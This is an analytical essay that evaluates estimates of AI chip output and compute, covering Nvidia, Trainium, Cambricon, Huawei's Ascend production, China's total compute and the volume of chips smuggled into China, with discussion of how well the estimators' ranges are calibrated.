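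Another statement from Nvidia suggests that Epoch AI's count is too low. Nvidia said that by April 2025 large cloud companies were deploying almost 1,000 racks a week, each with 72 Blackwell chips. That would be about 940,000 chips a quarter, whereas Epoch AI's table has about 650,000 for April to June. The weekly rate may have been a peak, though.

The gap is smaller in total computing power. Epoch AI's counts come to 10.7 million H100 equivalents, 7% below the total of about 11.6 million from Nvidia's counts.

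### Cambricon's annual report

Cambricon's annual report for 2025, *2025年年度报告* (2026), gives revenue of 6.5 billion yuan, up 453%, and the auditor gave an unqualified opinion. Epoch AI uses the report's counts of 127,673 units produced and 117,436 sold. These counts include small embedded ("edge") chips, which Epoch AI has to subtract to find the number of Siyuan 590s, the company's main data-centre chip.

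It does so with the growth rates that Cambricon reported, 409.84% for production and 201.57% for sales:

127,673 ÷ 5.0984 ≈ 25,042 units produced in 2024

117,436 ÷ 3.0157 ≈ 38,943 units sold in 2024

Epoch AI assumes that the 25,042 chips were all Siyuan 590s and that Cambricon sold them in 2024. The other 13,901 units sold that year would then be edge chips. Edge revenue in 2024 was 6.54 million yuan, or about 470 yuan per chip. In 2025 it fell to 3.39 million yuan, which equals about 7,200 chips at the same price. Subtracting those from the 2025 total of 117,436 leaves about 110,200 Siyuan 590s.

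Treating one year's total production as the sales of a single product is questionable, but it has little effect on the 2025 count. Even if Cambricon had sold no edge chips that year, the count would be only 7% higher.

Near the end of 2025, TechRadar's *This Chinese chip giant is boosting production* (2025) forecast a total of roughly 142,000 units for Cambricon that year. That is 11% above what Cambricon produced, 21% above what it sold, and 29% above Epoch AI's count of Siyuan 590s. TechRadar did not define its figure, so any of the three could be the fair comparison. Even an 11% error is not especially good for a forecast made with weeks of the year left.

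Analysts did better on 2024. Their estimates of 25,000 to 26,000 Siyuan 590s almost equal the 25,042 that Epoch AI derived. But some of them may have worked from Cambricon's previous annual report, in which case their agreement isn't evidence that they forecast well. Epoch AI derived its 2025 count from the disclosure, so the disclosure can't be used to check it.

### Figures that companies denied

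Companies also deny outside figures, which is less useful because a denial seldom includes the right number. In December 2025 Bloomberg reported that Cambricon was preparing to deliver 500,000 AI chips in 2026. According to the brokerage platform Longport, the company on 4 December condemned what it called misleading and false information about its customers, supply and capacity forecasts, and referred investors to its public disclosures.

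Cambricon gave much the same advice two months later, when a rumour about its revenue forecast set off a sell-off in its shares, according to Zheng (2026), *Cambricon Denies Rumor of Below-Expected Revenue Guidance After AI Chipmaker's Shares Tumble*. A company has good reason to deny a rumour this damaging, though a trader may also have had a motive for starting it.

The annual report helps test some of the denied figures. Alibaba's cloud division denied ordering 150,000 Cambricon chips, according to Caixin Global's *Cambricon's Meteoric Rise Collides With Harsh Reality Check* (2025). Cambricon sold only 117,436 units in total in 2025, so it can't have delivered an order of that size that year, though one spread over several years remains possible. Pandaily's *ByteDance Denies the Rumor of Placing A 1 Billion Yuan Order* reported that ByteDance denied ordering 40,000 of an earlier chip,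 which is more than Cambricon's entire production in 2024. These checks support the denials but don't show how many chips either customer bought.

### Calibration

| Quantity | Estimate | Range | Company's figure | Estimate ÷ company's figure | Made before the disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium2, first estimate | 2.5 million | 2–3 million, no probability given | 1.4 million | 1.79 | Yes |
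| Trainium2, later data-centre model | 1.9 million | 1.3–2.7 million (90%) | 1.4 million | 1.36 | No |
| Trainium2 in 2025, Morgan Stanley | 1.1–1.4 million | As given | About 1.1 million, inferred | 1.0–1.25 | Yes |
| Hopper | 4.3 million | 3.6–5.1 million, quarterly ends added | 4 million | 1.08 | No, and prices adjusted to it |
| Blackwell | 2.54 million | 2.17–2.97 million, quarterly ends added | 3 million, inferred from dies | 0.85 | No |
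| Average Hopper price, SemiAnalysis | $24,000 | None | $25,000, inferred | 0.96 | Yes |
| Cambricon units in 2025, TechRadar | 142,000 | None | 117,436 sold | 1.21 | Yes |

An estimator is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often its estimates turn out right. For example, about 90% of its 90% intervals should contain the true value. One miss proves little, since about one in ten should miss. The width of the intervals also matters, because a range of one thousand to one billion for Amazon's chips would almost certainly be right but of little use.

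No estimate in the table both has a 90% interval and predates the disclosure, so there has been no proper test of Epoch AI's 90% intervals for chip counts. The first Trainium2 estimate comes closest to being one, and it missed the disclosed figure.

Even ten proper tests would be too few to show reliably whether an estimator's 90% intervals are calibrated. An overconfident estimator whose intervals contain the truth only 70% of the time would still get at least eight out of ten right 38% of the time, while a calibrated estimator would get fewer than eight right 7% of the time. With thirty tests and a pass mark of twenty-five, the overconfident estimator would pass only 8% of the time, and the calibrated one would still fail 7% of the time.

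Those calculations assume that the tests are independent, but the Hopper and Blackwell counts rely on the same revenue and split between generations. Companies also tend to publish flattering figures, so estimates for chips that sell badly may never be tested. Amazon called Trainium2 its fastest-ramping chip launch ever. Intel missed its 2024 sales target of $500 million for its Gaudi AI chips, and appears not to have reported Gaudi revenue separately since.

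Epoch AI can't test its chip counts against withheld known answers, the way it tested its benchmark method for training compute, but comparing successive versions of its estimates at least shows how much they depend on particular assumptions. In January 2026, Epoch AI revised its TPU model after experts commented on the mix of chips and on Broadcom's margins. The revision raised the estimated number of TPUs by 5% and their estimated computing power by 36%. The increase in computing power is within the factor of 1.5 that Epoch AI usually allows, but it uses most of that margin.

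On this evidence, a range based on reported revenue is more trustworthy than one based on a guessed share. Epoch AI's Nvidia counts came within 15% of the company's figures, although hindsight helped somewhat, while its guess about Amazon's campuses contributed to a 79% error. Cambricon's next annual report should provide a better test because Bloomberg has already published its figure of 500,000 chips for 2026.

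## Which figures to believe on Huawei's chip output

Huawei doesn't publish how many Ascend chips it makes, so nobody can check estimates of its output against a company figure, as they can for Amazon or Cambricon. Outside estimates for 2025 range from 200,000 chips to more than 800,000.

### The estimates for 2025

Huawei's main AI chips that year were the 910B and the newer 910C, which joins two processor dies in one package. Epoch AI counts 600,000 910Cs as 460,000 H100e (about 0.77 each) and 200,000 910Bs as 70,000 H100e (about 0.35 each). The last column of the table uses those rates to convert each source's figure to H100e.

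| Source | Chips in 2025 | What the figure covers | Published evidence | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 | At most 200,000 | Huawei's production capacity, possibly without foreign dies | None | 70,000–155,000 |
| Bloomberg | About 300,000 | The 910C only | A news report | 230,000 |
| Bernstein, a brokerage | 700,000 | 350,000 of each chip | News reports of its conclusion | 390,000 |
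| SemiAnalysis, September 2025 | 805,000 | 653,000 910Cs and 152,000 910Bs | A model of wafers, dies and memory | 560,000 |

Bloomberg's figure for Huawei's output looks low because it leaves out the 910B, but it is close to Bernstein's number for the 910C. Bernstein's and SemiAnalysis's estimates differ by only 15% in total chips but by over 40% in computing power, because SemiAnalysis estimates nearly twice as many 910Cs, the better chip. The analysts mostly disagree about the 910C, and a forecaster who compares only their chip totals would miss this.

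### Wafers, dies and memory

Huawei needs processor dies and HBM for each of these chips, and whichever runs out first limits production:

finished chips = share that survive packaging × the smaller of (good dies ÷ dies per chip) and (HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

New dies come from SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, which prints them on silicon wafers. Patel and colleagues conservatively estimate SMIC's capacity for its most advanced processes at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. A standard wafer has room for about 80 dies of the 910C's size, roughly 665 square millimetres, but many are faulty, and the share that work is called the yield.

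Yield falls exponentially with the area of the die, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. In an illustration from a later study of Huawei, Epoch AI supposes that SMIC gets a 70% yield on a phone chip of 137 square millimetres. The same density of defects gives:

0.7^(665 ÷ 137) ≈ 0.18

If the phone chip's yield were 70%, only 18% of the 910C's dies would work, or about 14 per wafer. If it were 80%, 34% would work. An error of ten percentage points in the phone chip's yield therefore changes the estimate of working Ascend dies by almost a factor of two. At 20,000 wafers a month, the two yields give 3.4 million and 6.5 million working dies a year. This sensitivity probably explains why Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 950, uses two smaller dies of about 400 square millimetres each. At the defect rate implied by the 70% phone chip yield, 35% of those would work.

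Huawei also had dies in storage. According to Patel and colleagues, it obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC in breach of US export controls.

Memory was scarcer. Patel and colleagues estimate that China acquired 13 million stacks of HBM from abroad, including 7 million from Samsung in the month between the announcement of new American controls and their enforcement in December 2024. A 910C needs eight stacks, so 13 million would be enough for about 1.6 million chips. On this account, Huawei could have made more than 805,000 chips in 2025 with enough memory.

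### Does the official figure leave out TSMC's dies?

Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely in China, in which case the official figure and SemiAnalysis's could both be right.

The explanation doesn't fit SemiAnalysis's own numbers very well. If "entirely in China" includes the memory, the count for 2025 should be close to zero, because CXMT, China's main memory maker, had hardly shipped any HBM. (Kessler did say "at or below" 200,000, but that would be an odd way to describe a number near zero.) If it refers only to the processor dies, the count should be much higher than 200,000, because Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs.

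But SMIC may have made far less than that. The chips that SemiAnalysis counts for 2024 and 2025 contain about 2 million dies. If one package in five failed, Huawei would have used 2.5 million dies, still fewer than it got from TSMC, so it could have made all of those chips without any dies from SMIC. The Council on Foreign Relations raises this possibility, and Epoch AI cites a teardown of a 910C that found TSMC dies and Korean memory. A capacity of 200,000 chips with Chinese dies is therefore compatible with a total of 805,000. Kessler's word "capacity" also fits, since capacity doesn't include dies already in stock.

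The official figure is harder to believe as an estimate of everything Huawei made. SemiAnalysis puts 2024 output at 507,000 chips, and Bernstein's estimate is similar, at 450,000 for the 910B alone. If these estimates and the official figure were all correct, output would have had to fall by more than half in 2025, even though Huawei still had over 2 million TSMC dies and millions of stacks of memory. The main alternative is that the 2024 estimates were also much too high. The Financial Times did put that year's 910B production at only 200,000.

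The narrower reading is therefore more likely, but it is still a guess, and the officials may have been right about the total.

### Choosing, averaging and weighting

Epoch AI handles the conflict by preferring SemiAnalysis's figures, because they are the most detailed and SemiAnalysis has expertise in semiconductors. It rounds SemiAnalysis's figures to 600,000 910Cs and 200,000 910Bs, and estimates 530,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000.

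A detailed estimate is useful because other people can check parts of it. SemiAnalysis's estimate of 805,000 chips would require about 7.3 million stacks of HBM if 80% of packages work. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of China's 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million, which would be enough. But this check only sets an upper limit, so it doesn't rule out Bernstein's estimate of 700,000 chips or the official figure of 200,000.

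A detailed source can also contain errors. Patel and colleagues write that 20,000 wafers a month could produce "millions of Ascend die per month". At 80 dies per wafer, even a perfect yield would give only 1.6 million a month, so they presumably meant per year. They also say that SMIC was making silicon for nearly 1.5 million chips in 2025, but that Huawei would have finished only 1.175 million with unlimited memory. Neither problem directly affects the 805,000 figure, but both are reasons to treat it as a careful estimate with a fairly wide margin of error.

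Averaging avoids having to choose. The mean of the three totals is:

(200,000 + 700,000 + 805,000) ÷ 3 ≈ 568,000

No source gives this mean as its own estimate. If the Commerce Department left out chips with TSMC dies, the mean also combines one partial count with two full ones. Adding Bloomberg's 300,000 would lower it to about 501,000, but only because Bloomberg didn't count the 910B. Averaging the figures for the 910C alone makes more sense, since Bloomberg, Bernstein and SemiAnalysis all give one. That average is 434,000, well below the 600,000 that Epoch AI uses.

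A forecaster can instead give each source a probability. Suppose there is a 55% chance that SemiAnalysis is about right, 30% for Bernstein and 15% for the official figure as a total. These weights are only an example, though they roughly match the evidence so far. The expected number of chips is:

0.55 × 805,000 + 0.30 × 700,000 + 0.15 × 200,000 ≈ 683,000

| Method | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
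| Most detailed source, as rounded by Epoch AI | 800,000 | 530,000 |
| Simple average of the three totals | 568,000 | 370,000 |
| Weights of 55%, 30% and 15% | 683,000 | 450,000 |

(The last two rows assume that all of the official 200,000 were 910Cs, which gives that source the highest possible value.)

The weights affect the range more than the central estimate. With a 15% weight on the official figure, a 90% interval must extend down to about 155,000 H100e, because there is more than a 5% chance that the true value is that low. If the forecaster cuts that weight to 4% and gives the difference to SemiAnalysis, the expected value rises only from about 450,000 to 490,000 H100e, but the bottom of the interval rises to Bernstein's 390,000. Most of the disagreement about how uncertain Huawei's output is therefore depends on whether the official total has more than a 5% chance of being right.

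Epoch AI's interval starts at 450,000 H100e, nearly three times the maximum consistent with the official figure. It also excludes Bernstein's estimate, since Bernstein's mix of chips comes to only about 424,000 H100e even at the highest speed ratings that Epoch AI considers for each chip. The interval is reasonable for someone who already accepts SemiAnalysis's count and is unsure about the remaining details, such as the chips' speed, but it is too narrow for someone still deciding which source to believe. A better range for that reader is roughly 155,000 to 620,000 H100e, with most of the probability above 390,000.

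### Testing a conclusion against the extreme figure

Sometimes the forecaster doesn't need to settle the number at all. The Council on Foreign Relations wanted to know whether Huawei could rival Nvidia in total computing power. Its main scenario had Huawei making 400,000 chips in 2025, 1 million in 2026 and 2 million in 2027. It then doubled all three:

| Year | Huawei chips in the aggressive scenario | Nvidia chips assumed | Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's |
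|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million | 5% |
| 2026 | 2 million | 6.75 million | 4% |
| 2027 | 4 million | About 10.1 million | 2% |

Huawei's share falls even though its output grows fivefold, because Nvidia also sells more chips and each new generation is much faster. Huawei is far behind under every estimate of its 2025 output. If 800,000 chips gave it 5% of Nvidia's total computing power, it would have needed about 16 million to match Nvidia.

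The test depends on using an extreme figure, but 800,000 wasn't extreme, since SemiAnalysis's estimate was slightly higher and Bernstein's wasn't much lower. The Council said it was double the highest public estimates, but it may have misread SemiAnalysis. It reports that SemiAnalysis expected up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, because of the memory shortage. SemiAnalysis's September article gives a figure close to 1.5 million for SMIC's expected output in 2025, but its closest figure for finished chips is a limit of 250,000 to 300,000 for 2026. The Council seems to have combined the dies for 2025 with the chips for 2026, unless it was using a different SemiAnalysis estimate.

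The error only slightly weakens the argument. The Council assumed that all 800,000 chips were 910Cs, so its scenario has about 10% more computing power than SemiAnalysis's estimate. Doubling the scenario's total again, which really would make it extreme, would raise Huawei's share in 2025 to about 10%.

Other conclusions also depend on which source you believe, including whether Huawei's output grew in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 180,000 H100e in 2024. Its figure for 2025 implies that output almost tripled, while the official figure implies that it fell.

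### The forecasts for 2026

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei's output would shrink because the company would run out of foreign HBM by the end of the year. They expected CXMT to make only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They thought Huawei could make over 5 million with unlimited memory. Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to double production of the 910C, which would mean making about 600,000.

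A year later, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million chips in 2026, worth 880,000 H100e. It got there by adding up the sources of memory:

| Chip | Memory | Units | H100e, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | HBM left from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese firm | 240,000 | 120,000 |
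| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

If Epoch AI is right, SemiAnalysis's forecast was about five times too low, mainly because Huawei designed a chip, the 950PR, that doesn't need HBM. The 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, and Huawei intends it for the stage of inference in which a model processes the user's prompt, where bandwidth matters less. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory and judged it unsuitable for leading language models. Without the 950PR, Huawei would make 750,000 chips in 2026, equivalent to about 500,000 H100e, slightly less than in 2025. Patel and colleagues were right that HBM would limit Huawei's output, but they didn't expect the company to partly avoid that limit by designing a chip without it.

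They may also have been about right on Chinese memory. Epoch AI's count of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM is close to their 250,000 to 300,000, though each chip in that count needs less memory. This isn't independent confirmation, because Epoch AI takes its CXMT wafer figures from SemiAnalysis.

The foreign memory is harder to estimate. For the stockpile, Epoch AI starts with Huawei's 10.4 million stacks and subtracts 7.6 million for chips made in late 2024 and 2025:

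(10.4 million − 7.6 million) ÷ 8 stacks per chip × 0.8 ≈ 280,000 910Cs

Epoch AI attributes the other 150,000 to smuggling, which it infers from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung's memory. It assumes all the excess revenue came from smuggled HBM at $15 a gigabyte and calls the result "highly speculative".

If Huawei made only 200,000 910Cs in 2025, it used about 2 million stacks from its stockpile instead of the 7 million that Epoch AI's estimate requires. The extra 5 million would be enough for another 500,000 910Cs in 2026. A low figure for 2025 therefore allows a higher one for 2026, and an estimate of the two years together should be more reliable than an estimate of either year alone. Evidence that Huawei shipped far more than 430,000 910Cs in 2026 would also make the low official figure for 2025 more plausible.

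Epoch AI notes that its total agrees with a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips. But half of Epoch AI's total is the 750,000 950PR chips, a number which Epoch AI took from a press report of Huawei's plans. Both figures may reflect what Huawei hoped to make.

Huawei's expected revenue fits the estimate of 1.5 million chips less well. Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei expected $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, which is $8,000 per chip if it sells 1.5 million. Cambricon earned about $8,500 for each Siyuan 590 in 2025, and that chip has less than half the computing power of the average Ascend in Epoch AI's mix. Epoch AI assumes a price of around $20,000 for the 950DT. At that price, the 320,000 950DTs would bring in $6.4 billion, leaving less than $5,000 for each of the other chips. Huawei may sell its chips cheaply, or the $12 billion may exclude those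 it installs in its own data centres. If neither is true, the 1.5 million estimate is too high.

Huawei's public statements support claims of a shortage but don't give a number. Eric Xu, one of its rotating chairmen, said in September 2026 that the company couldn't satisfy demand even within China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. That is half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, although some of DeepSeek's may arrive later.

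The 2026 estimate is more uncertain than the 2025 estimate, but that uncertainty barely affects the comparison with Nvidia. Epoch AI puts Huawei's computing power in 2026 at less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% if every uncertainty is resolved in Huawei's favour. The Council on Foreign Relations got almost the same share from different chip counts.

### What the Horinger data centre adds

In November 2026 Epoch AI published a study of one of China's largest data centres, a Huawei site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. The study gives some physical evidence of where Huawei's chips went.

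Epoch AI estimated the Horinger data center's power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, as it does for other sites. Four buildings have cooling dense enough for AI, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts, according to TecnoAndroid's *Huawei, il data center di Horinger visto dallo spazio*. The estimate is plausible because the electrical substation can supply 304 megawatts and the backup generators 230. Cooling alone doesn't show that a building is used for AI, but Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, cite Huawei documents that describe the servers there as designed mainly for training and running large models.

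The images also help to show when each building began operating. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* treats a building as operating when it is structurally complete and coloured streaks in the image indicate that its cooling fans are turning. In March 2026 Building 4 had its cooling towers, but a crane still stood over it and no vapour was visible, so Epoch AI didn't count it as operating until May.

By August 2026 three buildings were running, with 170 megawatts of IT power and computing power equivalent to an estimated 81,000 H100 chips. That is about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre.

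Epoch AI's figure corresponds to about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs. If Huawei made 200,000 chips in 2025, this campus would hold more than half of that year's production, compared with 14% if it made 800,000. The larger share is hard to believe because Huawei also supplies other firms. But the three buildings opened over 14 months, so some of the chips were probably made in 2026.

The count also depends partly on the sales estimates. TecnoAndroid explains that Epoch AI worked out the number and type of chips from Huawei's sales, allowing for a delay before installation. If the sales figures were wrong, both might change, but the power estimate would not.

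Epoch AI also assumes that about 76% of the racks in the buildings are in use, a rate reported for the whole Horinger development area. A sixth building, due in early 2028, can reportedly hold 100,000 AI chips, so Epoch AI counts only 76,000, or about 37,000 H100e. Treating the announced capacity as a forecast of installed chips would give a figure 32% higher.

For 2025, Horinger is mild evidence against treating the official figure as a total, but it doesn't help us choose between Bernstein's 700,000 and SemiAnalysis's 805,000. It is even less informative about 2026. Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's output from 2024 to 2026 total about 1.6 million H100e, and Horinger holds 5% of that. Satellite images could confirm that Huawei made 1.5 million chips in a year only if researchers found many more of them, at sites whose contents they can establish without using the sales estimates.

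## How China's total compute is estimated

Besides Huawei's chips, Chinese companies use chips from smaller Chinese designers, chips bought legally from Nvidia and AMD, smuggled chips, and chips they rent remotely in foreign data centres. Nobody keeps public records of the smuggled and rented chips, but researchers have estimated both, and some of their estimates agree surprisingly well. That agreement is more convincing if the researchers used different evidence.

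### Adding up the chips

ChinaTalk gets its total of 2.8 million H100e by adding four estimates:

| Source of compute | Median, H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.35 million |
| Chips from Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

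Legal imports are the best documented, because the sellers are public companies. Nearly half of the legally imported compute comes from H20s. Most of the rest comes from about 116,000 H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023, and about 320,000 older chips, each with a little under a third of the computing power of an H100.

Huawei accounts for 78% of the compute from Chinese designers, so the dispute over its output also affects this estimate. ChinaTalk uses Epoch AI's figures for Huawei. If the US official figure of at most 200,000 chips in 2025 were right as a total, the Chinese designers' compute would fall to about 530,000 H100e or less, just below ChinaTalk's range.

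The low end of the range for the total is the sum of the four low ends, and the high end is the sum of the four high ends. If the errors were independent, the range would be narrower, at roughly 2.2 to 4 million. The wider range may still be more sensible, because the ranges for smuggled and rented chips are based largely on judgement.

Rented chips are the largest of the four categories and the hardest to check. The biggest variable is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and the American cloud company Oracle. Another analysis, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that Chinese companies rent between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. Taking into account how much compute is left after American labs have rented theirs, it concludes that the total is probably near 670,000 if press reports are accurate. ChinaTalk's estimate is similar, but both rely on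 reported projects, so they could miss the same unreported ones.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use the rented chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. A reader replied that Chinese restrictions on exporting user data are probably a bigger obstacle. The reader is likely right that the delay matters less, since chips in a training run mostly exchange data with each other, inside the data centre.

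### Working backwards from demand

A day later ChinaTalk published a second estimate, by a different author, based on the work that China's chips do. He estimated that chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and other uses would keep 237,000 H100e running around the clock. Chips that serve users are idle some of the time, so he divided by an assumed utilisation of 55%:

237,000 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 431,000 H100e for inference

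For training, he started from DeepSeek's published chip-hours for V3, added 50% because he suspected under-reporting, and scaled up to the whole industry. That gave 298 million H100e-hours a year. He assumed that training clusters are active for four months a year at 80% utilisation, or 2,336 hours:

298 million ÷ 2,336 ≈ 128,000 H100e for training

Together that makes about 558,000 H100e. Finally, he assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are working at any moment, with the rest in transit, being installed or held in reserve:

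558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million H100e

The two authors compared their totals only after finishing, and took the match as a sign that they were on the right track. The match is much less convincing because ChinaTalk's total depends on a percentage chosen in the last step. ChinaTalk considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible, which gives totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million. If the author had picked 25%, his total would have been 2.2 million.

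The last step also seems to count idle time twice, because the 558,000 chips already include spare inference capacity and training chips waiting between runs. If 20% is the share of chips working at a given moment, the estimate should divide only the number of working chips by 20%. That number is 237,000 for inference and, averaged over the year, about 34,000 for training. Dividing their sum by 20% gives 1.4 million, half the published figure.

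A low share of working chips is at least plausible. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), from a Chinese state research institute, found that use of AI computing centres varies widely, and singled out those built by local governments and state-owned companies as needing improvement. We can't determine from this whether the national average is 10%, 20% or 30%.

Official token counts can't establish how much compute China needs unless we know what kinds of models and tasks they cover. Chinese models processed 100 trillion tokens a day at the end of 2025 and 140 trillion by March 2026, according to the Fujian government (2026). A reader of ChinaTalk calculated that 140 trillion would require 7.3 million H100e. This follows if each H100e processes 0.8 million tokens an hour, the rate ChinaTalk used for business customers. But ChinaTalk also estimated that about 1,000 H100e could serve 300 million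 casual users at 1,000 tokens a day each, which is 12.5 million tokens an hour per H100e. At that rate, 140 trillion tokens a day would need only 467,000 H100e.

### How many chips were smuggled

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) makes the most detailed estimate of smuggling. It covers chips physically moved into China by the end of 2025, but not those rented abroad. The researchers estimated the total once from chips that went missing from legitimate supply chains and once from sales inside China.

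The first estimate starts from a list of alleged cases, drawn from indictments and press investigations, totaling about 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up 89% of that. In one, US prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion, which Epoch AI converts to about 141,000 H100e. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, and the difference of 50,000 chips comes to about 111,000 H100e.

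Chips that are missing in Malaysia aren't necessarily in China, and courts haven't yet ruled on most of the allegations. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's missing chips. It then multiplies the total by about 80% to allow for inaccurate reports, and divides by the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists have detected, with a median of 25%. Using the middle of each range:

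(106,000 + 56,000 + 30,000) × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000 H100e

The 30,000 here covers all the smaller cases. Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of about 530,000, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

Most of that uncertainty comes from the detection rate. In this calculation, about 154,000 H100e of the alleged smuggling is real. The total is 1.5 million if that is 10% of all smuggling, and 190,000 if it is 80%. Changing the detection rate alone can therefore change the total eightfold, which covers nearly all of Epoch AI's interval.

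Epoch AI gives the range as 10% to 80% in its main text but 10% to 60% in a footnote. A rate of 60% would give 256,000, so the inconsistency mostly affects the low end of the estimate.

Nobody can measure the detection rate directly, because the amount of undetected smuggling is unknown. Epoch AI instead draws on detection rates for other offences, citing 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It argues that chip smuggling is more like these offences than like drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender can reveal earlier shipments. This is a reasonable argument for a higher rate, but it doesn't show that the rate is 25% rather than 15% or 50%. Large schemes are also probably easier to detect than small ones, which a single rate doesn't account for.

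The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. For 2024 Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, based on reporters' counts, and between 204 and 12,000 chips per seller. The middle values, measured by ratios, are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips:

75 × 1,560 ≈ 117,000 chips

Some buyers import chips without a dealer. Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips go through dealers, which raises the total to about 143,000. For 2025 it uses a wider range for the number of sellers, and allows for much larger sellers between April and July, when the US had blocked sales of the H20.

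Epoch AI's simulation lets each seller's sales vary individually but also makes sellers tend to have good and bad years together. The range would be unrealistically wide if all sellers' sales moved in lockstep, and too narrow if they were independent. Over both years, this method gives an estimate of 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

### Why averaging gave a higher and narrower estimate

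Epoch AI combined its two estimates by averaging their random draws, giving more weight to the estimate from alleged cases. The combined median was 660,000 H100e, with an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Oddly, the median is closer to the estimate with less weight.

Suppose, for example, that two methods each give equal chances to totals of 200,000, 400,000 and 1.2 million, so each has a median of 400,000. Drawing one total from each method gives nine equally likely pairs, whose averages are 200,000, 300,000 (twice), 400,000, 700,000 (twice), 800,000 (twice) and 1.2 million. The median of these averages is 700,000, because a single draw of 1.2 million pulls a pair's average well above 400,000. The chance of getting 200,000 falls from one in three to one in nine, since both draws have to be low, and the same is true of 1.2 million. Averaging the draws therefore raises the median and makes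 the extremes less likely, without adding any evidence.

Epoch AI explains this effect, but it is worth asking whether the narrower interval is justified. Both methods estimate the same quantity, so a forecaster unsure which is right could instead pick one at random in each draw. With 60% of the weight on the alleged cases and 40% on the resale market, that would give a median of about 590,000 and an interval of roughly 190,000 to 1.9 million. (This assumes the usual lopsided bell curve for both estimates.)

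A narrower interval makes sense if the two methods use separate evidence. Their evidence is partly separate, but five small cases appear in both of Epoch AI's lists, and there may be a larger overlap. The Financial Times reported that smugglers sold more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips in China over a few months of 2025, and repeatedly mentioned Supermicro servers. Epoch AI can't tell how many of those servers came from the scheme that prosecutors later alleged.

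### Three smuggling estimates with shared inputs

Epoch AI compares its results with those of ChinaTalk and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS):

| Estimate | Chips | H100e | 90% range, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| ChinaTalk, 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 | 176,000–565,000 |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 | 189,000–1.29 million |

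Epoch AI's figures are higher, especially in H100e, because it assumes smugglers brought in more of the newest chips. ChinaTalk treated all the chips smuggled in 2024 as H100s or similar. With CNAS's mix, which includes older A100s, ChinaTalk's total for both years would be about 415,000 H100e instead of 452,000.

Still, each median falls well within the other estimates' ranges. This agreement is less reassuring because all three estimates depend on CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS and ran a similar simulation for 2025. Epoch AI took CNAS's ranges for the number of sellers in 2024 and for the chips each one sells. If CNAS misjudged how many chips a typical seller sells, Epoch AI's resale estimate and the other two are wrong in the same direction.

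ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both also rely on the Supermicro case and the Financial Times report. The Supermicro case added 72,000 H100e to ChinaTalk's 2025 median. In the calculation above, it accounts for more than half of Epoch AI's estimate from alleged cases. An acquittal would lower both estimates.

C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, counted diverted chips in six months of government records and concluded that its count almost certainly understates the true volume. Its findings overlap with Epoch AI's earlier work because both include Megaspeed.

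### What customs records add

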